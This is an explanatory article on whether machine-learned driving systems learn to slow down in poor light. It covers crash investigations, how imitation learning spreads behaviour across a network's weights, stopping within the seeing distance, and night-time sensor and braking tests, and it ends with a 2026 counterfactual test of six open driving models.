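# Low-light caution in machine-learned driving systems: whether it can be specified, located in the network and verified

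## How does a driving system learn from examples, and why does that make caution hard to find?

In a learned driving system, a neural network trained on data decides, wholly or in large part, how the car moves. Engineers collect recordings of driving and adjust the network until its output resembles them, instead of writing rules for how the car should behave. They would like the system to learn low-light caution, the habit of driving more slowly when there is little light, as at night or dusk, because drivers then notice a pedestrian or a stalled car later. The system may learn this habit from the recordings fully, partly, or not at all. No line of its code specifies the habit, so nobody can tell by reading the code whether the system has learned it. Researchers instead test the car's behaviour and take measurements inside the network, and some engineers prefer to put a separate written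 rule around the network.

### A crash at a blocked intersection

On 24 March 2017 a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, entered an intersection in autonomous mode at 38 mph (61 km/h), just under the limit of 40, with two Uber employees aboard. According to Insurance Journal's *Police Report on Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Tells Complex Tale* (2017), the signal turned yellow as the Volvo went in, and a Honda coming the other way turned left across its path. The Honda hit the Volvo, which struck a traffic pole and ended on its side. The crash caused no major injuries. One of the Uber employees told the police that there had been no time to react because traffic had created a blind spot. The Honda's driver had not seen the Volvo coming. One witness blamed the Volvo, saying it was trying to beat the light, but the police found that the Honda had failed to yield.

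So the Uber car was not legally at fault, but Mike Demler, an analyst at the Linley Group, a technology consultancy, thought it had driven badly. Traffic in the other two lanes had stopped, the car's sensors could detect this, and a driver who cannot see past a queue should slow down. He told the trade paper EE Times that crossing a blind intersection at that speed was "totally careless and stupid", and that Uber should explain why its car had done it, but the company kept silent.

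A month later, the robot ethicist Welsh suggested in *How do you teach a driverless car to drive?* that Uber might be unable to answer even if it wanted to. If deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) controlled the car, then "a complex state in a neural network" kept its speed up. An engineer could not point to a line of code such as "if vision is obstructed at intersection, slow down", or to a place where such a line was missing.

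Queued traffic, not darkness, blocked the view in Tempe, but both create the same problem. The sensors have not yet picked up the hazard, and the car has to respond to a gap in its view instead of an object in it.

### What a written rule offers

The alternative is a planner (the part of a driving system that chooses path and speed) whose rules engineers write by hand. One rule might cap the speed at Y when visibility is below X metres. A reader can find this rule, judge whether X and Y are sensible, and test it at visibilities just above and just below X. If the car still drives too fast in the dark, either the numbers are wrong, another rule took precedence, or the visibility estimate was off. That estimate may well come from a neural network, so a reader may understand the rule but not how the system estimated the visibility.

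Welsh's example was nuTonomy, which was then running a robotaxi pilot in Singapore and ranked its driving rules by priority. Not hitting pedestrians came first, and keeping up speed when safe came lower. In an emergency, the car would sacrifice a comfortable ride first. The company used machine learning for many purposes, but not for deciding what the car ought to do. Its chief operating officer, Doug Parker, said this made it very easy to go back after an incident and find out why the car had made the wrong decision.

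At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, another Uber test Volvo killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes software with separate stages that detected objects, classified them, predicted their paths and planned the car's motion, with fixed thresholds governing the brakes. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the software treated the case as an emergency and delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. If the car could not then avoid the collision within those limits, it sounded an alert and slowed only gradually.

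The investigators could trace this sequence from the first detection, 5.6 seconds before impact, to the start of the one-second delay, 1.2 seconds before impact. They could also identify that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber later removed the delay, changed how the software predicted paths, and ran the recorded sensor data through the new version. According to Uber, the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

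None of this made the 2018 car cautious. Uber allowed testing by day, at night and at twilight, according to the NTSB's full report. Written rules can be bad, but an investigator can discover that a rule is bad or missing, and an engineer can then change or add it.

The NTSB's description also casts some doubt on Welsh's premise. It covers the 2018 software, not the version that drove in March 2017, but since Uber's car had such written limits in 2018, the company probably had not left everything to a single network a year earlier. Demler's question may therefore have had a plain answer in Uber's code. Welsh's argument applies fully to systems that do leave everything to a single network, which were then mostly confined to research but are now used on public roads.

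### Learning by imitation

That system is the end-to-end model, a single trained network that turns camera images and the car's own state into a planned path and speed. Researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia built an early relative of it, a car that relied entirely on deep learning, as MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why* reported in 2016. According to a later article in the same magazine, quoted in Slashdot's *A Big Problem With AI*, the car followed no instructions from a programmer and had learned by watching a human drive. Its network turned camera images into steering commands but did not set the speed, so it could not have shown low-light caution.

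The basic way to train an end-to-end model is imitation learning, which means training a network to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. For one moment in the recordings, the training software takes the camera images, the car's speed and the path the driver then followed. It feeds the images and speed to the network, which predicts a path, for example as the car's position at every half-second for the next few seconds. The spacing of these positions also gives the predicted speed, since a faster car travels further in each half-second. The software measures how far the prediction is from what the driver did, then slightly shifts each of the network's millions of weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a great many times with other moments.

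The quantity that training reduces is the loss, in its simplest form the average squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ ‖²

Here xᵢ is what the car recorded at moment i, yᵢ is what the driver did next, N is the number of moments, θ is the full list of weights, and f(xᵢ; θ) is the network's prediction. Each update follows the rule

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

in which the gradient ∇L lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. In practice the software computes the gradient from a few moments at a time.

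A network with two weights is enough to show what this does to caution. Let it predict the speed a driver will choose from the brightness of the image, b, which runs from 0 for black to 1 for full daylight, and from the present speed, v:

predicted speed = w₁b + w₂v

Speeds are in tens of metres per second, so 1.5 means 15 m/s. At the start, w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 1, so the network predicts that the car will keep its present speed. In the first recorded moment, the scene is dark (b = 0.2), the car is doing 15 m/s, and the driver slows to 12 m/s. The network predicts 1.5, the driver's value is 1.2, and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The gradient is 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12 for w₁ and 2 × 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.9 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ falls to −0.012 and w₂ to 0.91, and the prediction for that scene drops to 13.6 m/s.

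The prediction has improved, yet the network has learned nothing about darkness. If anything it has learned the reverse, since a negative w₁ means that more light lowers the speed. The prediction was too high and both inputs were positive, so the update cut both weights, and it cut w₂ more because the speed was the larger number. Only a contrasting example puts this right. Suppose that in daylight (b = 0.9), again at 15 m/s, the driver keeps the speed unchanged, and that training then alternates between the two moments:

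| Stage of training | w₁ (brightness) | w₂ (present speed) | Prediction in the dark, m/s | Prediction in daylight, m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| After the dark example | −0.012 | 0.910 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| After the daylight example | 0.014 | 0.954 | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| After many passes through both | 0.429 | 0.743 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The finished network slows in the dark exactly as the driver did, but this caution depends on both w₁ and w₂. In both scenes, w₂ lowers the speed from 15 to 11.1 m/s. Brightness then adds 3.9 m/s in daylight and only 0.9 m/s in the dark. An observer would describe this as "slow down when it is dark", but the network computes "always slow down, then speed up again if it is light". A person searching the two weights for the first rule would not find it.

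### Weights, activations and features

A real network stacks many such sums in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Training fixes the weights, so they are the same at noon and at midnight, but the activations change with every camera frame. If a network in service detects that the road is dark, that information is in its activations, and the weights determine how those activations affect the output.

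A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something recognisable, such as a red light or a dark scene. Engineers don't have to choose the features. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes a research system from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that represents each object on the road as a list of numbers in a format learned during training. Some of the numbers might distinguish a fire truck from a tree trunk, and others might record where a pedestrian's arms and legs are. During training, error signals travel backward from the driving decision through the network and adjust what its earlier parts pass on.

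Nothing in this procedure favours a tidy arrangement. The loss depends only on the output, so a network that kept darkness in a single activation and one that smeared it over a thousand would score the same, provided that they drove the same. Nearly every example adjusts nearly every weight, with the result that one weight serves many behaviours and one behaviour draws on many weights. (Later methods, such as sparse autoencoders, try to sort the resulting mixture of activations into separate features.)

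The cause of a behaviour can be just as unclear. Suppose a trained car slows on unlit roads. It may be responding to the darkness, to lane markings that fade from view sooner, or to the hedges and bends on the unlit roads in its recordings. As long as these occur together in the data, learning by imitation doesn't determine which of them the network relies on.

The imitation loss measures how far the network's driving departs from the human driver's, not how dangerous it is. If a person crosses a blind intersection at 38 mph and meets nobody, the network learns from the recording that 38 mph is correct. Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made much the same criticism in Insurance Journal (2018), saying that cars that learn from fallible drivers will copy their unsafe driving. Welsh looked instead to reinforcement learning, in which the software scores the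 outcomes of the network's own actions. A car lying on its side counts as a bad result, and training shifts the network away from whatever led to it. This brings danger into the training, but it requires crashes to learn from, at least simulated ones, and what the network learns is still stored among its weights.

Utesch, Brandies and colleagues point out in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that a neural network's source code describes how the system learns, not how it will react, so regulators cannot establish that the car is safe through the usual review of source code. Karl Iagnemma, the founder of nuTonomy, who was building an alternative to end-to-end systems, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that the output of an end-to-end system was "a fairly inscrutable function".

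### What the companies say they run

Most real systems combine learned and hand-coded parts, and the term "end-to-end" does not always help distinguish the two. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, says the term describes a way of training rather than a design, since error signals can run through an entire network that still has distinct components.

Waymo's model is of this kind. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company trains the model end to end, but that the model also produces output an engineer can read, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road. A separate onboard layer then checks the paths the model proposes. This layer checks for physical limits and traffic law and is itself partly a product of AI, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Srikanth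 Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios added that such a standard favors Waymo, given its long head start.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, makes the opposite case. He describes one continuously trained network in which gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs", and argues that cars trained on human driving learn human values, as Teslarati reported in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page gave a less unified picture in mid-2026, when it still mentioned 48 networks and a "planning and decision-making system".

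Wayve, a London company that began supervised rides there with Uber in September 2026, says its driving software learns from experience and needs no hand-coded rules (The Free Press Journal, *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers*, 2026). But Shirouzu reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the system also computes a safety map of the traffic around the car and picks out safe paths. Nissan plans to sell a van with Wayve's software, and its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, said of the software to Reuters that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions".

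In the same article, Wayve's vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argued that written safety logic becomes brittle in unforeseen situations, whereas human drivers "adapt conservatively when they do not know what comes next". This is the caution that Demler found lacking in Tempe. The argument for doing without written rules therefore depends on a network being able to learn such caution through training, and whether it does has to be tested against evidence.

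### Three questions

Demler's complaint involves three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The simplest is whether the car slows down when it sees poorly. Researchers can test this without examining the system's internals, by putting the car through situations that differ only in lighting. Utesch and colleagues propose studying learned systems much as experimental psychologists study people, who are also black boxes. They would present controlled situations, record the reactions and build a model of the hidden process.

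Darkness, faded markings and hedges can all make the car slow down on the same roads, so watching it drive isn't enough to tell which one the network is responding to. Somebody also has to examine the network's activations and change them.

It is even harder to tell whether the car will always slow down. Utesch and colleagues note that two situations that look alike to a person may look very different to a machine, which may react differently to them. Even after a long run of successful tests at night, the car could still keep its speed on some dark street.

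The two-weight network slows in its one dark example, and the two weights produce the slowing jointly, but it will not always slow in the dark. Both training examples had the car at 15 m/s. At 2 m/s in the same darkness, the network predicts 2.3 m/s, so a car creeping along an unlit street would speed up, even though the network matches its training examples perfectly. All of this can be worked out by hand. With millions of weights, answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. A car may slow in every test without anyone knowing why, and an engineer may find a feature for darkness that has no effect on the speed. Even the simplest test also needs a speed that counts as slow enough. Demler, as Welsh quotes him, called 38 mph careless but did not name a speed that would have been right.

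## What should a car do when the light is poor?

The instruction "slow down in low light" is too vague for an engineer to implement. It does not specify how dark the scene must be, how much the car should slow down, or whether a well-lit street at midnight counts. A car that slows from 100 km/h to 99 at sunset would comply, and so would one that drives at walking pace under bright street lamps.

The instruction also ties caution to the wrong quantity, the light level. Darkness is dangerous because a hazard comes into view later, leaving less road in which to brake. A car should therefore be able to stop within its seeing distance, the distance ahead within which the system can reliably detect a hazard.

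### Stopping within the seeing distance

Let v be the car's speed, t its reaction time, a its deceleration under braking and d the seeing distance. During the reaction time the car covers v·t. It then brakes to a halt in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The total is the stopping distance, and the rule is

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving this quadratic inequality for v gives the highest speed the rule permits:

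v ≤ √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

Road engineers use the same calculation in reverse. The formula in TxDOT's *Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road-design manual, takes a road's speed and gives the distance that drivers must be able to see ahead. A car at night needs to calculate its speed from the distance it can see. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, solved the inequality for speed in this way for a car passing parked vehicles that might hide a child.

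Suppose that the sensors reliably detect a pedestrian on an unlit road at 50 m. The limit is then the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance. US road design assumes a human driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds and brakes at 3.4 m/s², the value given in the Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Design*. For that driver, the limit is √(72.25 + 340) − 8.5 = 11.8 m/s, or about 42 km/h. For an automated car with an assumed reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², it is √(9 + 600) − 3 = 21.7 m/s, or about 78 km/h. The human driver assumed in road design would need 123 m to stop from 78 km/h.

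Both pairs of numbers are choices. The design values are deliberately pessimistic. According to FHWA's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, more than 90% of drivers react faster than 2.5 seconds, and the average driver reacts in 1.1 seconds and brakes at about 5.4 m/s². Perception alone may take an automated car 0.4 seconds or less, but Graubohm and colleagues gave theirs one second because the brakes also need time to respond.

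| Assumptions | Reaction, s | Braking, m/s² | Limit at 25 m, km/h | Limit at 50 m, km/h | Limit at 100 m, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US road design | 2.5 | 3.4 | 25 | 42 | 68 |
| Average driver (FHWA) | 1.1 | 5.4 | 42 | 65 | 99 |
| Automated car (Graubohm and colleagues) | 1.0 | 6.5 | 46 | 71 | 108 |
| Automated car (fast reaction) | 0.5 | 6.0 | 52 | 78 | 114 |

The official figures may change. In *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design*, Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow (2025) recommended a reaction time of 2.2 seconds, with braking of 3.6 m/s² on fast or rural roads and 4.6 m/s² on slow urban ones. They based these values on the slower-reacting and softer-braking drivers in recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. At a sight distance of 50 m, a reaction time of 2.2 seconds and braking of 3.6 m/s² would raise the human limit by only 3 km/h.

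The half-second reaction time is the least reliable number in the table, because even with fast electronics, the software can take seconds to identify what it has detected. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) define reaction time as the time from when the hazard becomes visible to when the driver begins to act, for example by touching the brake pedal. By that definition, the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had a reaction time of about 5.4 seconds, including its built-in one-second delay. With that reaction time and braking of 6 m/s², the limit at 50 m would be 30 km/h.

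The road surface matters as much. FHWA gives a deceleration of 0.15 g on ice, about 1.5 m/s², which lowers the fast automated car's limit from 78 to 41 km/h with the same sensors and light. The formula also assumes a stationary obstacle. If an unlit cyclist rides toward the car in its lane at 18 km/h, the limit at 50 m falls from 78 to 62 km/h.

In the inequality, darkness affects the right speed only by shortening d. How much it shortens d depends on the sensors, the headlights and what the car has to detect.

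### What low light does to a camera

A camera pixel collects light as photons, separate packets that arrive at random. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. This random error is 1% in a bright scene with 10,000 photons per pixel, and 10% in a scene a hundred times darker, where it shows up as grain. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but amplifies the grain too.

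The camera can instead keep its shutter open longer, but this causes motion blur. At 50 km/h a car moves 1.4 cm during an exposure of a thousandth of a second, and 46 cm during a thirtieth. A dark coat and dark asphalt also reflect nearly equal amounts of light, and when the difference is smaller than the noise, the person's outline disappears. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, lists underexposure, noise, poorer colour and motion blur as the effects of bad light on a camera. Headlights help least at long range, where the car most needs them, because a pedestrian twice as far away receives about a quarter of the light and fills a quarter as many pixels.

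Lidar and radar avoid most of this because they supply their own illumination. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) describes a test in which researchers drove cars and SUVs past roadside lidars by day and by night and matched pairs of measurements taken with the vehicle within 15 cm of the same position. In all eight groups of measurements, the median ratio of laser points by day to points by night was between 0.98 and 1.04. The test measured echoes from large vehicles under controlled conditions, so it doesn't show how far away a lidar-equipped car would recognise a pedestrian.

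Recognition tests are harder to compare across lighting. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, a lidar-only detector scored 79.4 by day and 81.6 by night and beat the camera-only detector in both. The researchers had too few labelled pedestrians, buses and motorcycles at night and left them out, so the slightly higher night score means little, especially for caution around pedestrians.

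Fog, unlike darkness, shortens lidar's range. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) describes fog-chamber tests in which lidar picked up a human figure from only 13 m in dense fog, with too few points for reliable recognition, and from 47 m in lighter fog. With the fast automated car's values, those distances permit speeds of about 35 and 75 km/h. A car that relied on lidar would therefore have good reason to slow down in fog, even at noon, but perhaps none on a clear night. Radar works in both conditions, but its coarse resolution makes it poor at telling a pedestrian from other objects.

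Most cars still need their cameras to recognise what is ahead, so engineers try to improve camera detection at night. *Automatic Labelling for Low-Light Pedestrian Detection* (2025), for example, uses an infrared camera, which visible light hardly affects, to produce labels for training a detector that works on ordinary night images. Better training of this kind lengthens the seeing distance with the same headlights and camera, so a speed limit calculated for one version of the software may be wrong after an update.

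### Braking for pedestrians by day and by night

Automatic emergency braking is a much simpler task than driving, but its performance has been measured in production cars. The American motoring club AAA drove four recent models at 40 km/h toward a dummy that walked across their path (*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems*, 2025). At night, with low beams and no street lighting, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs, whereas their 2019 counterparts had hit it every time.

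Individual cars differed widely from the average. A Toyota Camry avoided the dummy in all five night runs and began braking 12 to 14.5 m away, at least as early as by day. A Honda Accord avoided it in all five daytime runs, when it began braking 11 to 12 m away. At night the Accord didn't react in two runs and began braking 9.9, 8.9 and 5.9 m away in the others. Stopping from 40 km/h takes 6.3 m even at 1 g, so the car could not have stopped in time in the 5.9 m run, and it hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h.

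These figures are not seeing distances, because an emergency system acts only when a collision is imminent. The Camry warned its driver at about 22 m and may have detected the dummy earlier. But the comparison shows that the same night can severely shorten one car's seeing distance without affecting another's performance in the same test.

Clothing can matter more than light. When AAA dressed the dummy in roadworkers' reflective clothing, the Accord hit it at full speed in all five night runs, but the same clothing made no difference by day. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) found a similar effect in 167 night trials of three small SUVs, with varied clothing and street lighting. A Subaru hit the dummy in 2% of its trials, a Honda in 84% and a Mazda in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda never slowed for a dummy with reflective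 strips on its limbs and joints, which help people recognise a walking human. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the software detected the strips as separate objects, whereas a driver would recognise a person.

Their trials also suggest that a car might try its high beams before slowing down. With the dummy in black on an unlit road, the Mazda's system cut the car's speed before impact by 30% on low beams and 68% on high beams. Under street lighting of 20 lux, which US guidance recommends for crosswalks, it cut the speed by 84% on low beams. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 trials with 212 vehicles and likewise found that cars braked later and more weakly at night on low beams than on high beams or by day.

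Crash records fit the track tests. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reported 27% fewer pedestrian crashes among cars with pedestrian braking than among those without, but no difference at night on roads without street lights. A summary of the study by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia adds that the reduction was about the same in daylight (32%) and under artificial light (33%). These cars were older than the ones AAA tested, and the size of the benefit is uncertain. MITRE's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) found a reduction of only 9% in single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles.

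### Three specifications that disagree

Engineers could write low-light caution into a specification in at least three ways, and two imaginary roads show where these differ. On a lamp-lit street with a limit of 50 km/h, a car's sensors detect a pedestrian at 120 m by day and 60 m by night. On an unlit country road with a limit of 100 km/h, they detect one at 200 m by day and 50 m by night. The fast automated car from the table needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h and 78 m from 100 km/h.

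"Always drive slower in the dark" requires a lower speed on both roads. On the street this gains little, since the car could already stop in less than half the distance it could see. On the country road the rule is too weak, because a car can comply by slowing to 95 km/h and still need 71 m to stop. The argument for the rule is that it requires only a light sensor or a clock, and it still works when a car overestimates how well its sensors are working. Night also brings dangers unrelated to the car's own sensors, such as other drivers who see less. About 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night, according to AAA, and a slower car does less harm whatever caused the collision.

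The rule "Drive slower only when the seeing distance requires it" leaves the speed on the street unchanged and cuts it to 78 km/h on the country road. It also covers fog and glare with no extra clause. But the car has to estimate how far away it would detect a hazard when none is present, and that distance depends on how "reliably" is defined. The Accord reacted to the same dummy on the same track in only three night runs out of five, so its seeing distance is different if "reliably" means three times in five than if it means 999 in 1,000. The distance also depends on whether the hazard is a pedestrian in white, a pedestrian in black or a roadworker in reflective strips. The specification therefore has to name the hazard and the detection rate, and different choices give different speeds.

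The rule "make no change if the car still detects every relevant object" allows a car with good lidar to behave differently from a car with a poor camera. Testers can check it against recordings in which people have labelled every object, and some tests of learned driving systems even count any different response to a darkened scene as an error. But the car cannot apply the rule on the road, because it has no list of the objects it has missed. The rule also passes a car doing 100 km/h if the country road is empty during the test, since the car has then detected every relevant object. To close this gap, the rule would have to count objects that might be there, out to the stopping distance, which would turn it into the seeing-distance rule.

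That rule is the best candidate for what low-light caution should mean, because seeing distance varied so much in the tests between cars on equally dark roads. A fixed night-time reduction makes sense as a fallback for a car that cannot estimate its seeing distance well.

### The price of too much caution

A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, but it also has to make progress. Graubohm and colleagues simulated how strictly following this rule slows a car when its view is blocked, though they did not simulate darkness. Their automated car drove down a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit, passing three parked recreational vehicles with about 33 cm to spare. It had to be ready for a pedestrian to step out from behind each one at 1.6 m/s. The car slowed to below walking pace at every vehicle, and the trip took 29.1 seconds, up from 16.8. With extreme assumptions (slow reactions,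 black ice and sprinting pedestrians), it took 76 seconds. Even in the 29.1-second trip, the car braked uncomfortably hard and could not have avoided hitting a child who ran out.

Darkness usually restricts a car's view less than a parked van does, because it leaves tens of metres of road visible. In both cases, designers must decide what to assume about the part the car cannot see. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, considered assuming that pedestrians might run out as fast as humanly possible, but rejected the resulting car speeds, below 1 m/s, as "too defensive". Graubohm and colleagues reply that developers should not settle such assumptions alone, because the assumptions determine which collisions society accepts.

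A slow car can also be a hazard to those behind it. Suppose a car keeps to 42 km/h on an unlit road where others do 90. Under the US design values, a driver coming up behind needs a gap of about 60 m at the moment they recognise how slow the car is, or they will hit it before they can match its speed. In the dark, drivers can tell little about a car's speed from its tail lights. Automatic braking in newer cars gives some protection. MITRE found 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes among cars that had it.

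Braking for things that aren't there carries the same risk, and poor light can make it more frequent. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a system in which a camera has to confirm obstacles that the radar reports. In the evening the camera still confirmed every real obstacle, so a designer who looked only at missed obstacles would see no problem. But 73% of its confirmations were false, compared with about 23% by day, because street lamps and reflective surfaces produced misleading edges in the image. The evening sample had only 92 cases, and the share of false confirmations also depends on how many real obstacles the sample contained.

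### What the law requires and what drivers do

Several legal systems contain the seeing-distance rule. Germany's road traffic regulations require drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see, or within half that distance on roads too narrow for oncoming vehicles to pass safely. Ohio's speed statute requires drivers to be able to stop within the "assured clear distance ahead", and Britain's Highway Code gives similar advice. None of these provisions gives a specific speed for driving in the dark.

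German law limits speed to 50 km/h when fog, snow or rain cuts visibility below 50 m. On motorways at night, drivers on low beams need not match their speed to the range of the headlights if the tail lights of the vehicle ahead are clearly visible and the gap to it is large enough. German drivers also may not obstruct traffic by going slowly without good reason, and many US states have a similar ban with an exception for safety. Drivers therefore have to judge what is likely to be on the road. German courts let them presume that adults on the pavement will not suddenly run out, as Graubohm and colleagues note, but drivers may not presume this of children.

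Rules written for automated cars are vaguer on this point. The EU's 2022 regulation requires "risk minimising behaviour" when a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist, including one hidden from view, might become imminent, but it doesn't specify a speed. Graubohm and colleagues found even less detail in US federal policy, which called for automated vehicles to yield to pedestrians and keep a safe distance.

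Human drivers hardly seem to follow the rule at night. In *Effects of weather conditions, light conditions, and road lighting on vehicle speed* (2016), Jägerbrand and Sjöbergh analysed nearly 60 million vehicle passages at 25 places in Sweden. They found no difference in speed between daylight, twilight and darkness that they could attribute to the light, with or without street lamps. Drivers did slow down for rain and snow, and more so on unlit roads. The study compared average speeds, so some drivers may have slowed where a particular road was hard to see. But a network trained to imitate drivers on roads like these would mostly learn to keep its speed after dark.

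## Do learned driving systems slow down in low light without being told to?

In September 2026 a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published a test of six driving models that anyone can download. When the researchers darkened the camera image, two of the models kept almost the same average speed, one slowed down, and three planned to drive faster.

### The same scene, darkened

To isolate the effect of light, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used counterfactual pairs, in which two inputs differ in one respect only. Ordinary day and night recordings also differ in traffic and roads. The researchers started from 236 real frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. Each frame showed a pedestrian in or near the car's path, typically 5 to 12 m ahead. A model received the frame as recorded, then with the pedestrian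 erased, then with the picture altered to look like night. The car's speed and the other inputs stayed the same. Each time, the model planned the next 2.5 seconds of driving, and the researchers compared the plans.

The darkening is a short calculation on every pixel. It weakens the colours to 45% of their strength, raises the brightness (from 0 for black to 1 for white) to the power 2.2, multiplies the result by 0.45, and adds a blue tint and random noise. Without the colour steps, this is

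new brightness = 0.45 × (old brightness)^2.2 + noise

White falls to 0.45 and a middle grey of 0.5 falls to 0.10. Because of the power, the darkest parts lose the largest share of their brightness. If a coat has a brightness of 0.2 and the asphalt behind it 0.3, they fall to 0.013 and 0.032. The difference between them is then smaller than the typical single-pixel noise of 0.027. A network can still find the coat by combining many pixels, but the coat is harder to detect.

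To check whether the pedestrian remained visible, the researchers ran a separate object detector on all the images. It found the pedestrian in every original frame, in 8.5% of the frames after the erasure, and in 89.9% after the darkening. So about nine in ten darkened frames still held enough information to locate the pedestrian. In the rest, a driving model may have had a real reason to change its plan.

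### Three models planned to drive faster

LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 are planners from one family. SimLingo, AutoVLA and Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 are vision-language-action models, which are driving planners built on a language model that can interpret images.

| Model | Sensors | Planned distance in unedited frames (human driver = 1) | Change in planned speed when darkened | Change in average clearance to the pedestrian, m | Effect of erasing the pedestrian ÷ effect of darkening |
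|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | camera | 0.50 | +37% | −0.37 | 0.23 |
| SimLingo | camera | 2.19 | +16% | −0.47 | 0.23 |
| LTF | camera | 0.79 | +12% | −0.24 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | cameras | 1.01 | −0.3% | +0.005 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | cameras | 1.13 | −2% | +0.03 | 0.25 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | camera and lidar | 0.88 | −8% | +0.15 | 0.47 |

In the unedited frames, DiffusionDrive planned to cover half the distance that the human driver covered, so even after its 37% increase in the dark it would cover only about 70% of that distance. SimLingo's 16% increase is more worrying because it already planned to go more than twice as far as the human. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, so real images of any brightness differ from its training data.

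Unfamiliar images may explain more of the differences in the table. AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5, which barely changed their speed, had both trained on data from nuScenes, while the four models that changed it by 8% or more had not. Some of what looks like a response to darkness could therefore be a response to images that are both dark and unlike the model's training data, though with six models the pattern may also be chance.

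DiffusionDriveV2 was the only model in the test that had lidar and the only one that slowed down, but lidar may not be the reason. DiffusionDriveV2 also differs from DiffusionDrive in its training, which includes reinforcement learning. And the filter altered only the images, not the lidar data, so DiffusionDriveV2 had less need to slow down than the other models.

The last column of the table gives the average displacement from erasing the pedestrian divided by the average displacement from darkening the scene. Yang and colleagues measured displacement as the distance between the planned positions with and without the edit, averaged over the 2.5 seconds. If one plan holds 8 m/s and the other follows the same path 10% faster, the gap grows from zero to 2 m and averages 1 m. AutoVLA's ratio of 0.44 means that darkening the scene moved its plans more than twice as far as erasing the pedestrian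 did. Since its average speed hardly changed, the plans must have become faster in some scenes and slower in others, or shifted sideways.

Yang and colleagues treat any ratio below 1 as a failure, and all six models fail. The comparison is a little unfair, because erasing a pedestrian changes much less of the picture than darkening all of it, and because many of the pedestrians required no reaction. Still, the models did little better when a reaction was necessary. In a second set of 246 scenes, also run with the car's speed set to 4 and 8 m/s, the researchers found 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. When the pedestrian was visible, the models genuinely avoided them in 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. Since the models hardly yield to pedestrians they can see, at least in this kind of test, they are unlikely to slow down because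 an unseen one might be there.

The ratio is also the better supported of the two lighting results. The researchers predicted from the Boston frames that it would stay below 1 in Singapore, and they wrote this down before computing anything for Singapore. The prediction was right for all five models they could test this way. They made no such prediction about speed.

### Was slowing down the right answer?

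Yang and colleagues write that "Lighting should not change what a driver does", and use the darkened frames to test how much a change they consider irrelevant can alter a model's plan. Their ratio measures the size of the effect but not its direction, so a model would fail whether it halved or doubled its speed in the dark.

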